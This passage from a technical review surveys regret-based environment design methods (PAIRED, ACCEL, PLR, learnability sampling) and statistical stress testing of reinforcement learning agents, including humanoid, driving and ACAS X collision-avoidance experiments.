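The researchers tried three remedies. One is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied choices, which they gave to the adversary and both agents. Another makes the protagonist imitate the antagonist. The last replaces the learned adversary with a program that makes random edits to existing levels and favours those with the highest estimated regret. On POET's walking task, random editing did better than the original PAIRED, but in mazes it did worse than the entropy bonus. To compare the entropy bonus with imitation, the researchers trained agents on mazes with 25 walls and tested them on 12 others:

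| Training method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 24% |
| Imitation only | 18% |
| Entropy bonus only | 45% |
| Entropy bonus and imitation | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Robust PLR draws levels at random, without a learned adversary, and trains on those with the highest estimated regret. The repaired PAIRED roughly matched Robust PLR on these mazes and beat it at car racing, so the original PAIRED's poor results were partly due to its tuning. When mazes could have up to 60 walls, however, the entropy bonus worked best on its own, without imitation.

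The round track would be an excellent find for a tester, because it is a simple level that one agent handles and another can't. But if the agent being tested were frozen, the adversary would keep producing that same level. During training, the protagonist's progress normally reduces the reward for old levels, which pushes the adversary towards new ones. A frozen agent makes no progress, so the adversary could keep earning reward from a single reliable failure. The tester would need some other source of variety, such as POET's ranking by novelty. The test couldn't use imitation, which works by changing the agent.

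### Regret that no agent can remove

A pair of T-shaped mazes illustrates the stalled learning that Beukman and colleagues warn of. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. Across the pair, the agent can do no better than guess, which gives an expected return of 0 and a regret of 1 on each maze. Ordinary mazes in the same design space have a regret of at most 0.9, so an adversary that maximises regret keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises on the mazes it could still learn. The theorem about success doesn't apply because no policy succeeds on both T-mazes.

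Their remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games, starting with the ordinary minimax regret game. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, removes those levels, and solves the game again on the rest. Each repetition preserves the original guarantee and can't increase the largest regret among the remaining levels.

Beukman and colleagues tested this in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the agent can see which lever it is, and on others it has to guess for ten times the stakes. Standard regret-based training concentrated on the guessing levels, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. With ReMiDi, it pulled the correct lever every time it could see the answer and guessed no worse when it couldn't. The researchers designed these experiments to contain irreducible regret, which they acknowledge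 had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Inexact estimates of regret also reduce the problem.

In a test of a frozen agent, irreducible regret can be mistaken for a weakness. If the adversary always puts the goal on the left, an antagonist that always turns left scores 1, while a protagonist that guesses averages 0. The regret is large even though the protagonist had no way to know where the goal was. The tester could detect this by running both agents on the mirror image of the maze, where the antagonist would fail every time.

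### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

PAIRED's guarantee applies at equilibrium, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that it probably won't. PAIRED's proof treats the game as a finite table of payoffs, but in practice both sides are neural networks that improve by small steps, and the classical theorem about zero-sum games doesn't hold in that setting.

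Their alternative, called NCC, gives up the network that builds levels. The adversary instead controls a list of probabilities y₁ to y_N, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. If sᵢ is the agent's regret on level i, the adversary maximises

Σ yᵢsᵢ + αH(y),

where H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities and α sets how much it counts. The sum rewards the adversary for choosing high-regret levels, and the entropy term stops it from putting everything on one of them. For any given agent, this problem has a single best answer, which the adversary can approach quickly if it learns much faster than the agent.

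Monette and colleagues prove that the agent then reaches a policy that small adjustments can barely improve. The proof requires bounded rewards, a limit on the length of each attempt and a sufficiently smooth policy network. The resulting policy may be only locally optimal, so a very different one could have much lower worst-case regret.

The guarantee covers only levels already in the set, which is a drawback for anyone interested in unanticipated obstacles. The adversary can choose among those levels but can't create new ones. The version that the researchers used in most experiments adds new random levels and often replaces regret with a different score, so the proof no longer covers it. That version beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. On mazes, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly, training on regret produced agents that did much better on their worst solvable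 levels.

### Solvable levels that the antagonist fails

PAIRED could serve as a test if a tester froze the protagonist and kept training the adversary and the antagonist against it. Each failure would then come with a recording of the antagonist solving the same level, which proves that the level is solvable. Dennis and colleagues hoped that methods like theirs would detect troublesome cases before deployment, but in their experiments the protagonist was always learning.

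Such a test would have a blind spot wherever the antagonist fails too. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, study mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts the agent can ignore both and walk around the door. In a small fraction, the door blocks the only route, and the maze suddenly becomes much harder. The following table compares such a maze with two others, assuming that success earns 1 and that neither agent has learned to use a key:

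| Maze | Best possible return | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Locked door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Failing at the locked door is as serious a weakness as failing at the long detour, but the adversary earns the same reward for the locked door as for a sealed goal. That reward gives the search no basis for building the maze again or reporting it. Further training may not help, because an antagonist that never gets through the door receives no reward for trying. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in control tasks where an agent must stay out of unsafe states.

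The blind spot is probably largest for the failures that matter most in stress testing. PAIRED's two agents learn by the same algorithm on the same levels, so both will often fail at an obstacle that neither has met. A tester therefore needs a reference agent with different strengths from the agent under test, and for mazes a shortest-path program would work. Another option is to train a fresh agent on each candidate level until it performs as well as it can, but this takes a lot of computation when learning requires many attempts.

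The problem can persist without an antagonist. Mead and colleagues estimate regret from errors in a single agent's predictions of its own return. To avoid rewarding impossible mazes, they exclude any maze the agent has never solved by giving it a score of zero, even if it is solvable.

*SPADE* (2026) adapts PAIRED's regret to language models by having the same model attempt a task with and without a hint. If the model does much better with the hint, the task is solvable but too hard for the model alone. The hint can supply an idea that two similar agents would both lack, such as the fact that the key opens the door. If the model fails even with the hint, *SPADE* classes the task as intractable, although a better hint might have been enough. Comparing the agent with many reference agents, as a later search for weaknesses in football agents did, makes it more likely that at least one of them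 solves the task.

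## ACCEL: editing the levels an agent handles worst

PAIRED trains an adversary and an antagonist alongside the agent, and the adversary is especially hard to train. Prioritised level replay (PLR), introduced in 2021, needs neither. It draws levels at random, keeps those on which the agent's estimated regret is high, and trains the agent on them. In 2022, *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced ACCEL, which does the same but also makes small changes to the levels it has kept. Both methods estimate regret from the behaviour of a single agent, and later studies found that the usual estimates often measure something other than regret.

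### Replaying levels with high estimated regret

PLR keeps a store of levels and chooses at random between two kinds of turn. On a search turn, it draws new random levels, runs the agent on them, estimates the agent's regret, and stores the levels with the highest estimates. On a replay turn, it trains the agent on stored levels, favouring those with high estimates and those it has not used recently, whose estimates may be out of date.

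The original PLR also trains the agent on the new random levels. A variant called Robust PLR only scores these levels and trains the agent on stored levels alone. The agent tends to learn more this way, despite training on less data, and is guaranteed to have a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

PLR is limited to the levels its random generator produces. If a random maze is usefully difficult, PLR can replay it but can't modify it to make new levels. As the design space grows and the agent improves, random levels at the right difficulty become rare.

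### Estimating regret from surprise

ACCEL and many versions of PLR use an estimate called positive value loss. It relies on a prediction that most reinforcement learning agents make anyway. Let V(oₜ) be the return the agent still expects when it sees observation oₜ at step t. If the agent then receives reward rₜ, its surprise at that step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where γ is the discount for delayed rewards. For an attempt that lasts T steps, the positive value loss is

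(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 ),

where the inner sum runs from step t to the end of the attempt, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later surprises lose weight. In words: for each step, add up the surprises from there onwards, counting later ones less. Replace any negative total with zero, then average over all the steps.

When γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the return the agent got from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.3 throughout an attempt. If it reaches a goal worth 1, the score is 0.7. If it fails, every inner sum is −0.3 and the score is 0.

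The score is therefore high when an attempt goes better than the agent expected. This is some evidence of regret, because an agent that occasionally beats its own prediction by a wide margin could presumably do so more often. But Mead and colleagues point out that hard levels tend to go worse than expected, and the formula counts those shortfalls as zero.

The main alternative estimate uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level. It subtracts the agent's predicted return from that maximum at every step and averages the differences.

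### Small edits to stored levels

ACCEL adds an editing stage to Robust PLR. A replay turn now has four steps:

1. Choose a stored level and train the agent on it.
2. Make a copy with a few random changes.
3. Run the agent on the copy without training, and estimate its regret there.
4. Store the copy if the estimate is high enough.

An edit to a maze adds or removes a block of wall or moves the goal. In POET's walking task, it raises or lowers one terrain parameter by a fixed amount, such as 0.2 units of stump height. ACCEL usually starts from the simplest levels, such as empty rooms. Stored levels become more complex as edits accumulate, and one lineage of mazes reached its 63rd generation.

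ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. If they do, a few edits to a level the agent handles badly will often produce a batch of others it handles badly. There are exceptions, since adding a single block can seal off the goal and reduce the regret to zero. The assumption doesn't need to hold everywhere, though, because ACCEL scores every edited level before storing it.

An experiment in mazes suggests that editing helps. When the researchers replaced the edited levels with an equal number of new random ones, the average success rate on 11 test mazes fell from 79% to 58%. They also trained a neural network to choose edits that would raise the score. The success rate with its edits was 74%, so random edits did at least as well as learned ones.

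### Results in mazes and on obstacle courses

The researchers trained agents on 15-by-15 grids and tested them on 12 other mazes, most of them designed by hand. ACCEL's agents solved the mazes in 90% of attempts on average, compared with 71% for PLR, 62% for random levels and 39% for PAIRED. When ACCEL started from random mazes instead of empty rooms, its agents succeeded in 88% of attempts, so starting from empty rooms made little difference here.

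They then tested the same agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt can last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's agents 25%, while the other methods failed. On mazes of 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, against 4% for both PLR and random levels.

The agents that succeeded in the large mazes roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping the wall on their left as they walked. The rule always works when all the walls connect. An agent that followed it strictly could circle the outer wall forever if the goal were beside a separate block of wall in the middle, out of view. The large test mazes don't contain that arrangement, so a high score on them can't rule out the weakness. ACCEL's edits could create such an arrangement, because they place blocks one at a time anywhere on the grid.

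On the walking task, the researchers generated 1,000 new courses for each agent, all in POET's "extremely challenging" category. ACCEL's agents solved 12% of them, compared with 1% for PLR's agents and 2% for agents trained with ALP-GMM, a method that adapts the range of terrain to the agent's recent performance. ACCEL's agents also succeeded in 12% of attempts on stairs, which they had never encountered in training.

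A direct comparison with POET was less favourable to ACCEL. The researchers used the published parameters to recreate six courses that POET's specialists had solved. ACCEL's average success rates on them ranged from 0% to 12%, although agents from nine of the ten training runs solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. The comparison is unequal because each POET specialist had practised on one exact layout, while ACCEL's agents faced a new layout every time.

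ACCEL needed far less experience than POET, but the researchers put its share of POET's time steps at under 0.05% in their introduction and under 0.5% in their results section. POET's settings fit the larger figure. POET trains 20 walkers, tries 512 altered copies of each at every training step and allows up to 2,000 time steps per attempt, or as many as 5 × 10^11 time steps in a full run. ACCEL used 2.07 × 10^9, about 0.4% of that maximum. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because many of POET's attempts must have ended early in a fall.

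### What the estimates actually track

Rutherford and colleagues looked more closely at the estimates because PLR and ACCEL had failed to beat random levels in one of the team's own tests. In that test, four simulated wheeled robots had to use laser distance readings to reach their goals among obstacles.

They examined the scores in a version with one robot. They used the best agent that PLR had trained to collect 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate. An estimate that measured regret should have fallen as success rose, but the highest-return estimate rose slightly. Positive value loss varied so much that levels the agent had mastered ranked alongside levels it could still learn from.

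The researchers suspect that the agent's predictions are the cause. A robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't tell an easy level from a hard one until it is well into the attempt. Suppose the agent can't tell the four invented mazes from earlier apart and predicts 0.36, its average success rate, in all of them. If its success rate on a maze is p, its positive value loss there averages p × (1 − 0.36), because only successful attempts count.

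| Maze | Success rate p | True regret | Positive value loss | Highest return minus prediction | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| B: long detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 |
| C: one turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| D: open room | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Positive value loss now ranks the open room first, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn there. The highest-return estimate can't distinguish C from D. If the predictions were accurate for each maze, both estimates would rank C above D.

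### Sampling by learnability

The last column of the table shows what Rutherford and colleagues call learnability, p(1 − p). Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the agent could still improve. The product is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and it is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails.

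Their method, Sampling for Learnability, measures p directly instead of relying on predictions. With its default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates, runs the agent on all of them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of the training levels come from this selection and half are new random ones. The extra attempts take little time in a fast simulator. In Minigrid mazes, they took about 2 of the 38 seconds in each round of training and evaluation.

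The stored levels differed greatly between methods:

| Method and score | Average success rate on stored levels | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, highest return | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, highest return | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL were mostly training agents on levels they could already solve. Sampling for Learnability beat the existing methods in all four settings tested: one robot, four robots, Minigrid mazes, and a family of grid worlds with changing rules and goals.

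Two further experiments suggest that the problem was the estimates of regret, rather than the idea of regret. In the single-robot task, the researchers gave one version an oracle (information that a practical method would lack). It drew only solvable levels and scored each by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This version matched Sampling for Learnability on both hand-designed levels and each agent's worst levels. In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the highest-return estimate in PLR and ACCEL with learnability, and both methods improved.

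Learnability is the better training method, but it excludes consistent failures by design, which is a serious drawback for testing. It selects maze C and gives maze B, the most useful of the four for a tester, the same score of zero as the sealed maze. The oracle score would rank B first.

### The worst few per cent of 10,000 levels

Rutherford and colleagues judged their finished agents by conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, rather than by learnability. CVaR is the average result in the worst α per cent of cases. In their test on 10,000 random solvable levels, described earlier, CVaR with α = 1 is the agent's success rate on the 100 levels where it does worst.

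Running the agent again on those levels is important because an agent can do badly on a level by chance. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every level has no special weaknesses. But if it attempted each of 10,000 levels ten times, it would succeed six times or fewer on about 130 of them. Its success rate on its 100 worst levels would be about 58%, but it would be about 90% if the agent attempted those levels again.

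On the single-robot task, all methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better than the existing methods over a wide range of smaller values of α, a difference that an ordinary average would have hidden. When the researchers repeated the test on Minigrid mazes with at most half the usual number of walls, the methods were nearly equal again.

This test is better than hand-picked levels at finding unanticipated obstacles because nobody has to guess where the agent is weak. However, it can find only the obstacles that the random generator happens to produce. If a troublesome arrangement occurs once in 100,000 levels, a sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it. If five levels in the sample share a fault, they are only 5 of the 100 levels that make up the worst 1%, so a tester should look at the individual levels as well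 as the average.

### A regret estimate for locked doors

The mazes with keys and locked doors that Mead and colleagues study are hard for all of these methods, because few random layouts force the agent to fetch the key. To address this, the researchers proposed a new estimate called maximised negative advantage in January 2026.

It starts from a simple argument. Suppose that actions have predictable effects and the agent's predictions are accurate. If the agent at some point reaches a position from which it expects a return of 0.7, then a return of at least 0.7 was possible from the start, ignoring discounts and earlier rewards. The agent could make the same moves again and carry on from there. With sₙ for the situation after n steps, this gives

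regret ≥ max over n of [ γⁿV(sₙ) + discounted rewards so far ] − V(s₀).

If an agent predicts 0.2 at the start, raises its prediction to 0.7 after finding the key, and then fails to open the door, the estimated regret is at least 0.5. Positive value loss for the same attempt, with γ and λ equal to 1, would be zero because the agent received no reward. The full score combines such comparisons over different numbers of steps and averages them over the attempt.

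Mead and colleagues trained agents with each estimate and tested them on hand-designed levels, with eight training runs per method. They also tried Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The average success rates were:

| Task and method | Positive value loss | Highest return | Maximised negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key mazes, PLR | 3% | 29% | 84% |
| Key mazes, ACCEL | 45% | 72% | 90% |
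| Sokoban, PLR | 13% | 36% | 36% |
| Sokoban, ACCEL | 16% | 51% | 21% |

Agents trained on random key mazes solved 52%, so PLR with either older estimate did worse than no selection. The new estimate helped greatly in the key mazes but more than halved ACCEL's success rate in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues suggest that the highest-return estimate may suit tasks where many of the levels the agent can solve are already difficult.

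Sampling for Learnability reached 68% on the key mazes but only 2% in Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible. Its advantage in the 2024 study evidently depends on a generator that often produces levels the agent can sometimes solve.

ACCEL's strong Sokoban result is also relevant to its central assumption, because one of the Sokoban edits adds or removes a box together with its target square, which changes the difficulty gradually. A door doesn't change difficulty gradually, because it either blocks the only route or makes no difference.

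For larger mazes, Mead and colleagues also built a new generator called DEGen. It is a neural network that fills in each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it. The network can then receive a reward for each part separately, instead of a single reward for the whole maze, which makes it easier to train than PAIRED's adversary. With the new estimate, the results on key mazes were:

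| Size of training mazes | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 | 93% | 84% | 90% |
| 17 by 17 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 21 by 21 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

The advantage is clear at the largest size, which fits the view that random draws and random edits become less effective as the design space grows. However, training takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

DEGen would be awkward to use as a test. It generates the maze in response to the agent's path, so when an agent fails, parts of the maze may not exist yet, possibly including the goal. A tester would have to complete the maze and check that it was solvable before counting the failure. The new estimate would also miss solvable mazes that the agent always fails, since it assigns zero to any maze the agent has never solved.

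### Editing the task as well as the level

Most of the experiments so far keep the kind of task fixed and vary the surroundings. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, vary both with a method called ATLAS. Their agent moves through up to six rooms containing keys, balls, squares and coloured doors, and receives an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". The researchers represent each instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which a specified event, one of 889 possible events, moves the agent to the next stage.

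When an instruction and a level were chosen separately, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because the instruction might mention something the level didn't have, such as a red door. Agents trained on random pairs learned to solve almost nothing. ATLAS applies PLR or ACCEL to pairs instead of levels, using the highest-return estimate. The share of solvable pairs in its store rose towards 100%.

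ACCEL's edits can change the level by adding rooms or moving objects, or change the instruction by adding, removing or replacing a stage. Using both kinds together worked better than using either alone. The researchers normally made seven to ten edits at once, and performance fell by about 40% when they made only one and by about 15% when they made three. The best step for a search can therefore be larger than the small changes described in ACCEL, perhaps because the level and instruction often both need to change for the task to remain solvable.

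Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then changed the generator so that instructions mentioned only objects present in the level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Agents trained on random pairs did as well as those trained with PLR or ACCEL, with about 92% success on 150 hand-designed problems. Most of the benefit of using regret in the original experiment had therefore come from filtering out impossible pairs, and a better generator could avoid those without measuring the agent's performance.

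The stored problems included a kind of trap that arises only from the combination of level and instruction. In some of them, unlocking a door made the task impossible, which can happen when a later stage requires the agent to stand in front of a locked door. No single edit specifies such a trap, and the search built it from ordinary doors and instructions. This is good evidence that editing levels and instructions together can produce obstacles that no one wrote into the generator. It doesn't show the search finding an obstacle its designers had missed, because the researchers had thought of this trap and included examples in their hand-designed set.

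### Editing against a frozen agent

The levels ACCEL has stored by the end of training would be a weak test of the agent it trained. In the original maze experiments, the agent could reliably solve only the stored levels with few walls and short routes early in training, but by the end it could solve almost all of the levels sampled, including the complex ones. For a stronger test, a tester would have to freeze the finished agent and start the search again.

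The search would also need a different score. For a frozen agent, this could be the failure rate on levels that a separate program has shown to be solvable. This is the oracle score from the 2024 study, and it ranks maze B first. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues wrote such a program for their own tasks. It works out which objects the agent can reach, tries the possible orders of unlocking doors, and checks whether the agent can still complete the instruction. Measuring failure takes repeated attempts, but it doesn't require the agent's internal predictions, which an outside tester may not have.

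Editing would be useful in such a test for diagnosing failures, a use that hardly matters in training. Once the search finds a failure, the tester can remove walls one at a time until the agent succeeds, to learn which part of the level caused the failure. Other edits show whether the failure is isolated or part of a wider weakness.

Finding the first failure is harder, because if a capable agent succeeds on every level in the store, all the scores are zero and ACCEL's edits become a random walk. The tester would need a finer measure, such as how many extra steps the agent took, to tell which levels bring the agent closer to failing.

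The search may also keep returning to one weakness. In a small grid world with lava, the ACCEL researchers measured the share of the highest-scoring levels that descended from ten ancestors. That share was much larger when the store of levels was small and received no new random levels, and agents trained that way did worse. In a test, the same concentration would produce a long list of failures that mostly repeat one fault. A larger store and a steady supply of random levels reduce the problem, although the researchers expect larger design spaces to need a mechanism that rewards variety.

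## Searching for rare failures in driving, humanoid control and aircraft collision avoidance

POET, PAIRED and ACCEL train an agent while they search. Engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving vehicles usually have a finished agent that almost never fails, and they want to know how it could fail and how often. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that is very good at finding a failure can be much worse at estimating the probability of failure.

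### The cost of random testing

Suppose an agent fails with probability e in each episode (one attempt from start to finish). The chance that n random episodes contain no failure is (1 − e)^n. After 1/e episodes that chance is still about 37%, so a tester who has seen no failures needs at least about that many episodes to support a claim that the failure rate is below e. For 95% confidence, the tester needs about 3/e episodes, which lowers the chance to 5%.

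*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car maker for which the harm of one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring a near-collision rate of one in a billion encounters takes billions of simulated encounters.

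The problem also arises with ordinary research agents. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used fewer than 300,000 episodes to train each simulated humanoid to stand. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than it took to train the agent.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

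A tester could run fewer episodes by training a program to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. But the program needs examples of failure, and a reliable agent provides hardly any. Each episode also counts only as a success or a failure, so the results don't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, in which every successful attempt earns the same reward.

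Uesato and colleagues got their examples from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often during training. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the starting condition and outcome of each training episode, leaving out the early period when the agent failed very often.
2. Train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.
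3. Draw many random starting conditions and pick the one where the network considers the finished agent most likely to fail.
4. Run the agent from there. If it succeeds, return to step 3.

This saves time because a prediction takes far less time than an episode. The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate, as long as the network ranks the starting conditions well. If it overestimated every probability a hundredfold, it would still pick the same starting conditions.

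In the driving experiment, the starting condition was the shape of a race track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the humanoid experiment, it was a standing pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The researchers took the poses from episodes in which another trained agent, the reference agent, had stayed upright. Its success is good evidence that the falls were avoidable.

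The researchers tested five agents in each experiment and measured the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure:

| Experiment | Random testing, median (range) | Failure predictor, median (range) | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

The speed-ups in running time are smaller because training the predictor takes time. With training included, finding a failure took about 6 minutes instead of 2.7 hours in driving, and about 76 minutes instead of 77 hours for the humanoid.

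Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the finished agent on every starting condition that had made it fail in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes. One humanoid agent had learned to handle all of its recorded starting poses but still fell from others. The predictor found such failures because it could generalise from the recorded poses to new ones.

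The search covered a narrow range of conditions because the researchers deliberately excluded any outside the agent's training distribution. It could find an awkward pose that nobody had thought of, but it could not test a slippery floor or a second car on the track.

### From finding failures to estimating their probability

A search that concentrates on difficult conditions makes the agent fail much more often than it would in normal use. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that when prompts are designed to make language models state falsehoods, their success rate measures the models' vulnerability under pressure, not how often such errors occur in practice.

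Importance weighting corrects for this if the tester knows how common each condition really is. Let p(x) be the probability of starting condition x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure from x then counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. With cᵢ equal to 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n episodes is

(1/n) Σ cᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose 1% of starts are hard, and the agent fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 1,000 random episodes contain one failure on average. A tester who uses hard starts half the time will see about 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. Hard starts are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. With 50 failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, which matches the true rate. It is much more precise than an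 estimate from random episodes because it is based on about 50 failures instead of one.

The correction is less reliable if the tester misjudges which starts are hard. Suppose the agent also fails on one in 1,000 of the supposedly easy starts, which makes the true rate about 0.002. There is a 61% chance that the agent fails on none of the test's 500 easy starts, and the estimate is then about 0.001, half the true rate. If the agent fails on one of them, that failure gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 0.003. The estimate is right on average, but in any single test it is likely to be far from the true rate.

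Testing hard starts even more often makes this worse. If the tester used easy starts only 1% of the time, a failure on one of them would have a weight of 99 and push the estimate to about 10%. Testers commonly guard against this by drawing a fixed share of the tests from the normal distribution, which limits the size of any weight. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this approach, called a defensive mixture, to obtain guarantees from a limited number of samples.

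Uesato and colleagues drew starting conditions at random and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, so a condition with a predicted probability of 1% was kept 10% of the time. They proved that this rule gives the most precise estimate possible if the predictions are correct.

They then counted how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. Driving took 750 episodes, compared with 11,000 for random testing, and the humanoid took 15,000, compared with 510,000. These improvements of about 14 and 34 times are far smaller than the 198 and 3,100 times for finding a failure. A search can stop at the first failure, whereas estimating the rate means accounting for every kind of failure that contributes much to the total.

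The researchers argue that their predictor must have covered the failures well, since the estimates would otherwise have varied wildly. They could check this because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes. Testers who need the method can't run that many episodes, so they might not notice that a whole class of failures was missing.

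Estimates can also help a developer choose which version of an agent to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The version they chose with the failure predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose with random testing. Later versions weren't always more reliable, so releasing the last one would have been a poor strategy.

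### The most likely path to a near-collision

Unlike the humanoid search, which chose only the starting condition, adaptive stress testing also chooses events during the episode, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. In 2018 a standards body accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS, the system that large aircraft already carried.

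Almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. A car coming the other way can always swerve into the lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A reinforcement learning algorithm acts as the adversary and receives these rewards:

- **At each step,** the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it chose.
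- **At the end, after a failure,** a fixed bonus.
- **At the end, without a failure,** a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs two manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 100 each. The adversary is rewarded more for the first route, because the second has a combined probability of only 1 in 10,000. The bonus has to be large enough that finding a failure takes priority over finding a likely one. The miss distance measures how close each harmless encounter came to a collision, which gives the adversary a signal that the humanoid experiment lacked.

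The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state, so their adversary controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It tried different sequences of seeds, returned to the promising ones and varied how they continued. Replaying a sequence reproduced the encounter exactly.

A near-collision meant two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random search found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the adversary then made things worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, they couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search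 had missed it.

In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond. By the time one pilot began the climb that ACAS X had advised, that pilot's aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. Other cases depended on very sudden or unusual manoeuvres, which the researchers considered extremely unlikely in real flight.

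The most interesting find involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, in which one sends the other a message not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others fly around it. The search produced encounters in which all three received conflicting messages, so all three followed the same vertical instruction and gained no separation. The testers had not put this design fault on any list, but when Lee and colleagues reported it, the developers said it was a known problem.

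The researchers also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled badly and TCAS handled well. TCAS's success showed that the near-collision was avoidable, much like the antagonist's success in PAIRED. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision, and the reverse search found 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it deliberately warns pilots later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Like PAIRED, this comparison can miss failures that both systems share, such as the three-aircraft coordination problem, which the developers of both were working on.

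Finding the most likely failure also doesn't give the total probability of failure. Suppose one path to a collision has a probability of one in a million, and a million other paths each have a probability of one in a billion. The search would return the first path, even though the others together are a thousand times as likely.

### A commercial truck in 2026

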